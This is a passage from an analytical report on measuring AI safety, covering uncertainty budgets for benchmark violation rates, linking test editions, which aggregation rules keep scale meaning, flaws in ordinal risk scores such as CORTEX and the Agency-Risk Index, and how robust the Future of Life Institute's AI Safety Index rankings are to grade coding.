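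- **Choice of settings.** The violation rate may depend on the temperature and on the operator's standing instructions. If it varies across plausible settings with a standard deviation of 2 points and the tester tried only one setting, this adds 2.0 points.

If the four errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.8 points.

| Source | Uncertainty with 500 prompts | Uncertainty with 5,000 prompts | What would reduce it |
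|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | 1.0 | 0.3 | More prompts |
| Repeated runs | 0.7 | 0.2 | More runs or more prompts |
| Judge error | 1.5 | 1.5 | More answers checked by experts |
| Choice of settings | 2.0 | 2.0 | Testing more settings, or specifying one in the measurand |
| Combined | 2.8 | 2.5 | |

Two standard deviations either side of 10% gives a range of about 4% to 16%. A tester who ignored the judge's errors and the choice of settings, and treated all 2,000 verdicts as independent, would report 12.6% with a range of about 11% to 14%. That range is much narrower and excludes the corrected rate of 10%.

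Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 5,000 would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 2.8 to 2.5 points, and even an unlimited number would leave it at about 2.5. Specifying the settings in the measurand would reduce it to 1.9 points with the original 500 prompts, but the result would then apply only to those settings.

The budget omits contamination, the model's recognition of the test and mismatch between the test prompts and real requests. JCGM warns that leaving out a meaningful source of uncertainty can break a traceability chain or lead to a wrong decision about whether a result meets a limit. Repeating the test may not reveal such omissions. If one laboratory repeats a test with the same equipment over a short time, agreement between its results shows only repeatability. Reproducibility is agreement between results from different laboratories, operators and measuring systems,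 so a second laboratory with its own judge might expose an error that the first laboratory makes every time.

Suppose a second system has a corrected rate of 14%, also with an uncertainty of 2.8 points. If the two tests used different prompts, judges and settings, the uncertainty of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. The two rates differ by 4 points, so these tests don't clearly show that the systems differ.

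If both systems took the same test, some of the errors would affect them equally and cancel when we subtract one score from the other. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty of the difference would fall to √(2 × 2.8² × 0.1), or about 1.3 points, and a four-point gap would be fairly convincing. A shared test can support "A is safer than B" even when neither system's own rate is well known. But the tester has to check that the errors are shared, since a judge can make different errors on different systems.

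### What current safety benchmarks report

The review of 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests that few publishers do this kind of analysis. The reviewers included benchmarks intended to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. They coded by hand which risks each benchmark covered, how it quantified them and how it connected its scores to the real world.

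| What the reviewers found | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for its severity levels | 14 | 7% |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Tests on a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Bases its definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |

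Most of the acknowledgements counted in the 94% are disclaimers, so the figure is less encouraging than it looks. Some benchmarks report confidence intervals, and a few use repeated runs or vary the wording of prompts. A metrologist would want a number for each important source of uncertainty, since readers cannot judge from a disclaimer whether a three-point lead is meaningful. The reviewers also object to calling a pass/fail rate a probability of unsafe behaviour when it is only the observed frequency on a particular set of prompts. They describe their own counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements.

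They found few attempts at traceable calibration. One exception was MEDFAIR, which links fairness scores for medical AI to established measures of clinical performance. Their proposal for other benchmarks is a "calibrated frequency":

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. About 0.05% of real requests concern self-harm and 0.14% concern hate or toxicity. Multiplying these shares by the non-refusal rates gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 real requests and 1 unrefused hate or toxicity request in every 15,000, a sixfold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show.

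In metrology, however, calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known values. The formula only reweights the benchmark's results by how common each kind of request is. It assumes that the system refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, and nobody has counted real failures to check this. It also counts every answer as a failure, even a harmless one.

A broader group of more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss priorities for AI safety research. In the resulting statement, *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better metrology to make comparisons between systems more reliable and to reduce the need for large safety margins, such as the guard bands that testers leave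 below a limit.

National metrology institutes have begun to work on this. *Reality Check* had five authors who were at the National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's metrology institute. Schwartz and colleagues regard metrology as the basis for combining random and systematic errors in AI evaluation. But they mainly want to change what is measured, from a system's outputs in a fixed test to what happens when people use it. They propose field tests and red teaming in realistic settings.

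Field tests come closer to measuring the harms that readers care about, but they are harder to repeat because users and circumstances change. Researchers could use the two kinds of test together by running several systems through the same benchmark and then through field tests, to see whether lower benchmark scores went with fewer failures in use. This would give the benchmark the kind of evidence that hardness tests have from their correlation with tensile strength.

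### Comparing one edition with the next

When a system's score changes between two editions of a benchmark or index, the cause may be a change in the system, a change in the test, or chance. JCGM requires the description of a reference to include when it was in use. This matters because references can change. Low reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed its own version of the Rockwell C hardness scale, which generally gave higher values than the version American industry had been using, so the same piece of steel could get a higher number without becoming harder.

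A publisher can avoid this problem by keeping the whole procedure fixed, including:

- the prompts and the number of attempts at each;
- the judge, its instructions and the scoring rule;
- the settings of the system under test;
- the aggregation rule, and the comparison group if the publisher normalises scores within a group.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the exact model version, the date of access, the random seeds and the wording of every standing instruction. Without these records, nobody could tell which version a score described if a company changed the model behind a product name.

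Publishers can seldom keep every part of a test fixed for years. Prompts leak, providers withdraw the models used as judges, and new risks appear. Publishers also revise what they assess, as the Future of Life Institute has done with the indicators in its AI Safety Index. A publisher who changes the test needs a way to link the new edition to the old one.

The most direct way to link two editions of a test is to run an old system on the new edition. Suppose a company's 2025 model had a violation rate of 12% on that year's edition, and its successor has 9% on the 2026 edition. If the 2025 model gets 7% on the 2026 edition, the new edition is easier for that model, and the successor is two points worse, even though its 9% is three points below the older model's original 12%. This comparison is valid because both models took the same test, but the tester must still have access to an unchanged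 copy of the older model.

If the company has withdrawn the older model, the publisher can use common items, which are prompts that appear in both editions. The tester can compare the two models' results on those prompts alone, or fit an item response model that uses them to put both editions on one scale. Either method assumes the common prompts measure the same thing in both years. If they have leaked, the newer model may have learned to refuse those specific requests. The tester can check for this by writing new prompts of the same kind. If the newer model refuses these much less often than the common prompts, the common prompts no longer reliably link the two editions.

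Every link adds uncertainty, just as every calibration does in a traceability chain. Suppose linking one annual edition to the next has an uncertainty of 1.5 points and the errors are independent. Comparing the first edition with the fifth requires four links, with a combined uncertainty of √4 × 1.5, or 3 points. If the score fell by two points each year, the fall between neighbouring editions would be hard to distinguish from linking error, but the total fall of eight points over four years would be much clearer.

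## Do sums, averages and products keep the scale of their parts?

Linking editions keeps one test comparable over time, but a composite index combines several tests, and the combination can lose scale information that each test had. Roberts and colleagues extend the definition of a meaningful statement to statements that involve several scales. The truth value of such a statement must stay the same under admissible transformations applied to each scale independently.

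Suppose a publisher scores two AI systems on how many attacks succeed per 1,000 tries and how many days the developer takes to repair a weakness, with higher numbers being worse. System A has 2 successful attacks and takes 9 days, while system B has 6 and takes 4. Both indicators are on ratio scales, so it is meaningful to say that B's attack rate is three times A's.

| Formula | A | B | Worse system |
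|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, attacks per 1,000 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 6 + 4 = 10 | A |
| Sum, attacks per 10,000 | 20 + 9 = 29 | 60 + 4 = 64 | B |
| Product, attacks per 1,000 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 6 × 4 = 24 | B |
| Product, attacks per 10,000 | 20 × 9 = 180 | 60 × 4 = 240 | B |

Neither system changed. Counting attacks per 10,000 multiplies the attack rate by ten but doesn't change the repair time, so the attack rate has ten times as much influence on the sum. The same change multiplies both products by ten, which preserves their order and ratio.

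Welsch gives an example with real data in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution in the Netherlands fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. If phosphorus is instead expressed as the amount of nitrogen that would have the same effect, which is ten times as much, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, falls with either unit.

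### Which aggregation rules survive

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) shows which aggregation rules avoid such reversals. The answer depends on the indicators' scale type and their comparability, meaning whether changing the unit or zero of one requires the same change in the others. If the time to detect an attack and the time to repair the damage are both in days, anyone who converts one to hours should convert the other too. An attack rate and a repair time have separate units, so either can be converted alone.

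Ebert and Welsch require that raising an indicator never lowers the index and that tiny changes in the indicators never reverse a clear ranking. The last row of the table follows from their result for interval scales.

| Indicators | Example | Rules that give a meaningful ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales, shared unit | days to detect and days to repair | any rule whose ranking stays the same when one multiplies every value by the same number, such as a sum, a product or a minimum |
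| Ratio scales, separate units | attack rate and repair time | weighted geometric mean |
| Interval scales, shared unit and zero | two temperatures in °C | weighted arithmetic mean and some more complicated rules |
| Interval scales, shared unit, separate zeros | days counted from different starting dates | weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales, separate units and zeros | capability scores from two unrelated indices | ranking by one indicator alone |
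| One interval scale and one ratio scale | capability score and attack rate | ranking by one indicator alone |
| Ordinal scales, separate levels | expert ratings from two unrelated rubrics | ranking by one indicator alone |

Separate units lead to the geometric mean because trade-offs between proportional changes must then be the same at all values. Suppose the publisher considers (2, 9) and (4, 3) equally bad, so doubling the attack rate exactly offsets cutting the repair time to a third. If new units multiply every attack rate by five and every repair time by two, the pairs become (10, 18) and (20, 6), and the index must still rate them equal. Suitable units can turn (2, 9) into any pair of positive numbers, so doubling the first number and dividing the second by three must leave the index unchanged from any starting pair.

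If we plot the logarithms of the two indicators, equally bad pairs therefore lie on parallel straight lines. The ranking then depends only on

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂,

which is the logarithm of x₁ to the power w₁ times x₂ to the power w₂. When the weights add up to 1, this is the weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, it ranks systems in the same order as the plain product.

If the zeros are arbitrary too, the ranking by products depends on where they are set. Adding 20 to every attack rate would make A's product 22 × 9 = 198 and B's 26 × 4 = 104, so A would be worse instead of B. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero, so a publisher who multiplied its scores by an attack rate would get a ranking that depended on where Epoch had put the zero.

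### What the geometric mean costs

A single zero makes the whole product zero. A system with no successful attacks scores 0 whether its developer repairs weaknesses in a day or a year, and it ranks ahead of a system with one successful attack per 1,000 and one-day repairs. The publisher could avoid this by adding 1 to every value, but the ranking would then depend on units again. With attacks per 1,000, A would score 3 × 10 = 30 and B 7 × 5 = 35, but with attacks per 100, A would score 1.2 × 10 = 12 and B 1.6 × 5 = 8.

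The geometric mean also lets a good result on one indicator compensate for a bad one on another. With equal weights, halving the repair time makes up for doubling the attack rate. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, nevertheless consider its treatment of uneven performance an advantage. They cite the Human Development Index, which combines countries' health, education and income and switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Welsch likewise calls the geometric mean relatively "prudent".

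The geometric mean penalizes a very bad score more than the arithmetic mean does, but only when higher numbers are better. Scores of 1 and 99 have an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of about 10, because the low score pulls the geometric mean down much further. When higher numbers are worse, as with attack rates or pollution, the geometric mean understates the bad score instead. A system with harm scores of 1 and 99 gets about 10, which mostly hides the 99.

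Multiplying success rates instead of failure rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system's two defences fail against 1% and 40% of attacks, while another system's defences each fail against 10%. The products of the failure rates are 0.4% and 1%, so the second system looks worse. The products of the success rates are 59.4% and 81%, so the first system looks worse.

When two defences fail independently, the right product depends on how attacks work. If an attacker must get past both, multiplying their failure rates gives the probability that the attack succeeds. If getting past either one is enough, multiplying their success rates gives the probability that the attack fails. Expected harm is also a legitimate product, because multiplying the probability of a loss by its size gives the average loss over many similar cases.

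### Ordinal indicators and Arrow's theorem

When each indicator has its own ordinal scale, an index can use only the order of the systems on each indicator. If one system is higher on the first of two indicators and another is higher on the second, relabelling the scales can turn their four ratings into any others with the same order on each indicator. The index must therefore always follow the first indicator in such conflicts, always follow the second, or always declare a tie.

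Declaring a tie whenever the two indicators conflict leads to a contradiction. Suppose three systems have ratings of (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3). The system with (2, 4) is lower than each of the others on the first indicator and higher on the second, so it ties with both. Those two must then tie with each other, but (4, 3) is higher than (3, 1) on both indicators. So the ranking has to follow the same indicator in every conflict.

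In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general version of this result for elections. With at least three candidates, a rule for combining voters' rankings into one ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions only if one voter dictates the result. In an index, the indicators correspond to the voters and the AI systems to the candidates.

Adding up ranks breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that the order of two candidates must not depend on how voters rank the others. Suppose system X is safer than system Y on two tests and Y is safer on a third. With only these two in the table, X's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and Y's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so X ranks as safer overall. If two more systems come between Y and X on the third test and behind both on the others, X's total rises to 6 and Y's stays at 5, so Y now ranks as safer overall.

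Welsch points out that this matters little for a fixed list of candidates, but that an index published over time keeps adding to the list. Rankings can then go in a circle, as they did when "riskier" meant "worse on most hazards". In Welsch's example with three pollutants, comparing each period with the one before shows pollution rising twice, but comparing the third period directly with the first shows it falling.

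If all the indicators use the same levels, so that "level 2" means the same on each, a publisher can also summarise them by their highest, lowest or median rating. Any relabelling that preserves the order of the levels must then apply to every indicator at once, so the same rating stays highest, lowest or median. Averages still depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. This includes averages of letter grades like those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which codes an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

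### Weights are exchange rates

A sum of indicators with different units can be meaningful if the publisher states how much of one is equivalent to a unit of another. Welsch's example is the pollution of water and soil by plant nutrients, where a kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten kilotons of nitrogen. Phosphorus therefore gets a weight of 10 and nitrogen a weight of 1, and anyone measuring nitrogen in pounds can adjust its weight in the sum to match.

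In the example of systems A and B, suppose one more successful attack per 1,000 is as bad as w more days of repair. A then scores 2w + 9 and B scores 6w + 4, so B is worse when w is above 1.25. The unweighted sum sets w at 1 if the publisher counts attacks per 1,000 and at 10 if it counts them per 10,000. The ranking reversed because changing the unit implicitly changed w.

Min-max normalisation removes the units, but it makes the exchange rate depend on the sample, because the full range of one indicator counts as much as the full range of the other. Suppose A and B are grouped with system C, which has 12 successful attacks per 1,000 and takes 10 days to repair. Attack rates then range from 2 to 12 and repair times from 4 to 10, so ten attacks per 1,000 count as much as six days, and w is 0.6. A's normalised scores average 0.42 and B's average 0.20, so A is rated worse.

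Now system D joins the group, with 3 successful attacks per 1,000 and a repair time of 29 days. The range of repair times is now 25 days, which raises w to 2.5. A's average falls to 0.10 and B's stays at 0.20, so adding D reverses their order and makes B the worse of the two, although neither system has changed.

Welsch therefore considers normalisation by observed values unsuitable for comparisons over time. A publisher can use fixed end points instead. One air pollution index that Welsch lists uses 50% and 500% of the American air quality standards. The scores then don't depend on the rest of the sample, but the publisher still has to justify those percentages.

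Min-max also works badly with the geometric mean, because it turns the lowest value of each indicator into zero. A has the lowest attack rate and B the lowest repair time, so both their products would be zero. Dividing every value by a reference, such as the group's average, avoids this. If all systems have the same weights, the reference cancels out in the ratio of two geometric means.

In a geometric mean, the weights determine how percentage changes in the components offset each other. If the attack rate has twice the weight of the repair time, a 1% rise in the attack rate offsets a fall of about 2% in the repair time. The choice of weights can change which component set ranks first. In Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge's data on poverty and social exclusion in the European Union, Sweden ranks first when each country gets the weights most favourable to it, but sixth when every country gets the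 weights most favourable to the EU average.

The nonprofit SaferAI publishes the weights it uses to rate AI companies' risk management, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces some of them. Risk analysis and evaluation counts for 25% of the overall score, and setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of that 25%. Within the risk tolerance score, defining the tolerance counts for 80% and the process for setting it counts for 20%. The definition has three equally weighted parts, one of which is a qualitative definition.

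Multiplying these shares gives the qualitative definition a weight of 2.3% in the overall score and the process a weight of 1.75%. A company can therefore make up for losing 30 points on the qualitative definition by gaining 40 on the process. This kind of compensation affected the published results. xAI scored 57% on setting a risk tolerance and Meta 24%, but Meta scored higher on risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, by 36% to 31%.

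In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a later assessment for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the safety policies of twelve companies. The median score was 18%. They calculate that a company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

This imaginary company would beat the median under any positive weights, because no real company does better on any criterion. The "triple" figure depends on the weights and on the percentage that the assessors assign to each level of performance. For example, a company rated 75% on everything has triple the score of one rated 25% on everything. If the assessors had assigned 40% to the lower level, the ratio would be less than two.

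### Multiplying ratings

Many organisations rate a hazard's likelihood and severity on short ordinal scales and multiply the ratings. Suppose both scales run from 1 to 4. A hazard with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 scores 6, and one with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 4 scores 4. Relabelling the top severity level from 4 to 10 keeps the levels in the same order, but the second hazard now scores 10 and ranks above the first. The geometric mean doesn't solve this, because it is only guaranteed to preserve a ranking when a scale's unit changes.

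A risk matrix replaces the product with a grid that labels each combination of likelihood and severity, for example as "low" or "high". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) takes an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and colleagues, who applied an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week.

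Both leaks would arguably count as frequent. The matrix rates one leak "medium" because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the other "high" because its spill is larger. But at five ounces an hour, the "medium" leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the "high" one. The error arises because the top frequency level covers both hourly and weekly events.

Krisper also criticises failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies in a third rating for how easily people can detect the problem. The product therefore mixes the size of a hazard with the chance of catching it, and better detection can greatly reduce the result without reducing the harm that an undetected failure would do.

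Ratings can represent more than order if the publisher defines the levels that way. In the car industry's method, which Krisper also describes, engineers add ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, each on a roughly logarithmic scale. If every level stood for ten times the one below, adding ratings would amount to multiplying the underlying quantities, apart from rounding. In practice, the borders between levels are vague. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next begins at "once a month or more often". According to Krisper, one borderline rating can halve the required development effort.

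### Three AI risk scores built from ratings

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores individual hazards from 1 to 64. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for types of AI vulnerability. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal et al., 2025) uses an Agency-Risk Index to decide how closely to supervise AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own.

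| Score | Formula | Inputs | Strongest comparison that holds under any order-preserving coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA hazard score | frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability) | frequency rated 1 to 4; the other four rated 0.5, 1 or 2 | one hazard scores higher than another if none of its five ratings is lower and at least one is higher |
| CORTEX | 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R, where U = 1 − exp(−k × L × I) | likelihood L (0 to 5) and impact I (1 to 5); five modifiers between 0 and 1 for social context (C), governance (G), technical exposure (T), deployment (E) and remaining risk (R) | one vulnerability scores at least as high as another if none of its ratings or modifiers is lower |
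| Agency-Risk Index | sum of the ratings ÷ 36 | twelve capabilities rated 0 to 3 | one agent scores higher than another if none of its twelve ratings is lower and at least one is higher |

In NVIDIA's formula, severity consists of duration and speed of onset. No input measures how much harm a hazard does, so a permanent annoyance that begins instantly gets the highest possible severity. A high detectability rating means that a hazard is hard to detect, and a high predictability rating means that it is hard to predict.

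The coding can also determine which of two hazards ranks higher. A hazard with a frequency of 3 and the middle level on everything else scores 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. A hazard with a frequency of 2 whose effects are permanent but gradual and hidden but localised scores 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5. If the middle level were coded as 1.25, halfway between the other two, the first hazard would score 18.75 and rank higher.

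Simkin and colleagues include a template in which safeguards reduce a disinformation hazard from 49 to 5. No combination of the listed levels gives 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), and even if one did, a claim of "90% less risk" would depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. But if the safeguards lower some ratings and raise none, the score will fall whatever numbers are assigned, as long as they keep the levels in order.

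NVIDIA's preliminary assessment uses a better rule for ordinal data. It rates a model's use case, capabilities and autonomy on the same five levels, then gives the model the highest of the three ratings. The result is a sound ordinal rating, provided that a given level represents the same amount of risk on all three.

The published CORTEX scores match a k of 3, with L × I divided by its maximum of 25. Muhammad and colleagues scored 29 groups of vulnerabilities for a general-purpose chatbot, using the same modifiers for all 29. The modifiers add 0.438 to every score, so two groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438. The highest score, 0.770 for discriminatory outcomes, is 1.76 times the lowest, but this ratio mainly reflects the constant that the modifiers add.

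With the exponential formula Muhammad and colleagues use, U grows more slowly as L × I increases. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. They chose the formula for the opposite effect, to make scores rise disproportionately for the most dangerous combinations.

The value of k doesn't affect the ranking within one system, but it can affect comparisons between systems. With the default modifiers, prompt injection in a general-purpose chatbot (L × I = 20) scores 0.756. Deployment drift, a decline in performance after release, scores 0.742 in a medical diagnostic assistant if it has the same rating as in the chatbot (L × I = 6). With k at 4, which the paper also suggests, the scores are 0.773 and 0.778, so the order reverses. The paper's 10,000 simulations for each vulnerability randomly vary the ratings and modifiers but don't test the choice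 of coding, weights or k.

The Agency-Risk Index rates an agent on four items each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how far it keeps its memory between sessions). Scores above 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 put the agent in higher tiers, with more monitoring. An agent with the top rating of 3 on all four autonomy items and 0 on the other eight scores 12/36, or 0.33, and so does an agent rated 1 on all twelve. If a rating of 1 counted as 0.5 instead, the second agent would score 0.17 and fall into the lowest tier, while the first would still score 0.33.

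Wang and colleagues justify equal weights by arguing that the three dimensions pose fundamentally distinct challenges. They note that a highly autonomous agent that cannot adapt has different risks from a highly adaptive one with no memory. The average does not show that difference, so their argument supports reporting the three scores separately more than averaging them.

The more ratings a score combines, the smaller the share of its comparisons that hold under every coding. A grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity has 300 pairs of cells. In 200 of them (67%), one cell is at least as high on both ratings, so its product is at least as high under any positive coding that preserves the order. NVIDIA's five ratings can combine in 324 ways, and one combination is at least as high on every rating in only about 24% of pairs. For the twelve ratings in the Agency-Risk Index, the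 share is less than 1%. It may be higher among real cases, because high ratings often occur together.

### Indices that start from test results

Other publishers calculate scores from test results instead of ratings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, with lower scores for safer models. The tests cover help with dangerous biology, resistance to attacks, overconfidence on academic questions, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text-based games. When the index launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 33.6.

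If each test result has a fixed meaning, so does the average, and two averages can be meaningfully compared as summaries of those tests. Using them to compare risk assumes that a point matters equally on every test, so that five points less overconfidence on academic questions would make up for five points more help with dangerous biology. The claim that one model is safer than another holds for every weighting of the tests only if that model does at least as well on all six and better on at least one.

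Concordia AI publishes separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest value of each index rose by 17% to 50% over a year, but does not give the formula for the indices. These percentages are meaningful only if the zero point of each index is not arbitrary.

The same announcement describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which contains every model for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. The frontier depends only on how models rank on each score, so recoding either score with any increasing function would leave the same models on it.

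### When a sorting aid is enough

The main defence of multiplying ratings is that the products help people decide what to examine first. Muhammad and colleagues call their baseline scorecard a triage tool. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of each risk score gives little insight, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. A team with 200 hazards and time to examine only 20 closely needs some way to choose, and it may have too little data to estimate probabilities and losses for all 200.

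Multiplying ratings is enough for this purpose if a mistake only delays a closer look and the team checks whether the order depends on the numbers assigned to the rating levels. Welsch similarly suggests computing many versions of an environmental index with different normalisations and aggregation rules, and reporting how often they agree.

Suppose four hazards have likelihood and severity ratings of (4, 4), (2, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 1). Under any positive coding that preserves the order of the levels, (4, 4) scores highest and (1, 1) scores lowest. The other two can swap places depending on the coding, so the team should treat them as unordered and look at both, or find more information.

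The defence does not cover every use that publishers propose. Simkin and colleagues also want engineers to use the scores to make trade-offs between different kinds of risk. An engineer who accepts more of one hazard to reduce another needs to know how much worse one is than the other, and so does a manager who divides a safety budget in proportion to the scores. The ratings don't contain that information. For such decisions, Krisper recommends estimating ranges for probabilities and losses in real units. In the fuel leak example, converting both leaks to pounds per week was enough to correct the ranking.

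## Does the scale type change the rankings that get published?

A reader can test how much the coding of ordinal ratings matters in practice by checking which parts of a published ranking would stay the same under any other coding. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suits this test because the institute publishes letter grades for each domain as well as an overall score.

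### From reviewers' letters to a company's score

The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies, with each reviewer covering the domains closest to their expertise. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

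The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade point average scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. It publishes the domain scores only as letters. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

Most neighbouring grades on this scale are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but the step from F to D- is 0.7. Moving up from F therefore counts for about twice as much as any other step. The scale was designed for students, and the institute gives no reason why AI safety grades should be spaced the same way.

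### Which rankings survive a different coding

The table lists each company's six domain grades from best to worst, regardless of domain.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Domain grades, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F |
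| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C-, D, D-, F, F, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D, D, D-, F, F, F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D-, D-, F, F, F, F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D-, F, F, F, F, F |

One company's grades have first-order stochastic dominance over another's if, with both sets sorted from best to worst, each grade is at least as good as the other company's grade in the same position and at least one is better. The dominant company then has a higher average under every numerical coding that preserves the order of the grades.

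Seven of the eight neighbouring pairs in the ranking pass. OpenAI, for example, matches or beats Google DeepMind at all six places. Of all 36 pairs of companies, 35 pass, so for these letters the grade-point coding hardly affects the order.

The exception is Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, by 0.88 to 0.87. The two companies have the same letter grade in five domains. In the sixth, Governance & Accountability, Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai has an F, so no coding that preserves the order of the grades can put Z.ai ahead.

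Rounding explains the contradiction. The overall grades match scores rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ although it is closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 earns an F although it is closer to a D- (0.7). If the institute rounds domain scores in the same way, an F could mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letters are then compatible with an overall score between 0.57 and 1.07, and Alibaba's with one between 0.68 and 1.12. Z.ai must have scored slightly higher than Alibaba in domains where they share a letter.

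A lead of 0.01 is too small to support a ranking anyway, so the institute could reasonably report a tie. Even in a domain graded by all seven reviewers, if one reviewer raised Alibaba's grade from F to D-, its overall score would rise by 0.7/(7 × 6), or about 0.017.

The sorted letters cannot show whether the choice of scale matters in the earlier step, when the institute averages the reviewers' grades. Suppose two reviewers give one company a B+ and an F, and both give a second company a C-. On the grade-point scale, the averages are 1.65 and 1.7, so the second company ranks higher. If each step between grades is worth one point, from 0 for an F to 12 for an A+, the averages are 4.5 and 4, and the first company ranks higher. The institute could run the same test on the confidential grades and publish the result without revealing who gave which grade.

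Sorting also treats a C- in one domain as equivalent to a C- in any other. A stricter test, which also rules out any effect of the weights, requires at least as good a letter in every domain and a better one somewhere. Thirty of the 36 pairs pass this test in the published order. Besides Z.ai and Alibaba, five pairs fail:

- Meta over Z.ai;
- Meta over Alibaba;
- Z.ai over xAI;
- Alibaba over xAI;
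- xAI over DeepSeek.

In all five pairs, one company scores higher in Current Harms and the other scores higher in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. Z.ai, for example, has a C- in Current Harms and xAI has an F, but xAI is one letter ahead in each of the other two domains. With the letters converted to grade points, xAI would overtake Z.ai if every domain other than Current Harms had more than 1.7 times its weight. A reader who cares most about catastrophic risk might well choose such weights.

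### Ratios, gaps and changes of grade

Anthropic's score of 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is twice as safe. The ratio depends on scoring an F as 0. If an F scored 1 and every other grade also rose by 1, the scores would be 3.66 and 2.32, a ratio of about 1.6, with the same order and gaps. Nothing suggests that an F, the lowest grade, means a complete absence of safety.

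Comparisons of gaps are unreliable too. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and Meta leads Z.ai by 0.44, so Meta's lead is larger. Recalculating from the published letters gives leads of 0.45 and 0.48, so Meta's is still larger. But with one point per letter, Anthropic's lead is 1.33 and Meta's is 1.17. The order reverses because Z.ai has three Fs and Meta has one, and the grade-point scale makes the step up from an F unusually large.

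The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31. In the summer edition, OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because the boundary between the two grades is 2.3. A fall of 0.03 points therefore changed OpenAI's grade, while Google DeepMind has the same grade as OpenAI despite scoring 0.27 points lower.

Between the two editions, the institute also added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use, and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven. OpenAI's grade in Current Harms nevertheless rose from C- to C. Its grade also rose in Existential Safety but fell in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. Sorted from best to worst, its winter grades were B, B, C+, C+, C- and D. These are higher than the summer grades near the top of the list and lower at the bottom, so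 whether OpenAI got worse overall depends on how the letters are converted to numbers.

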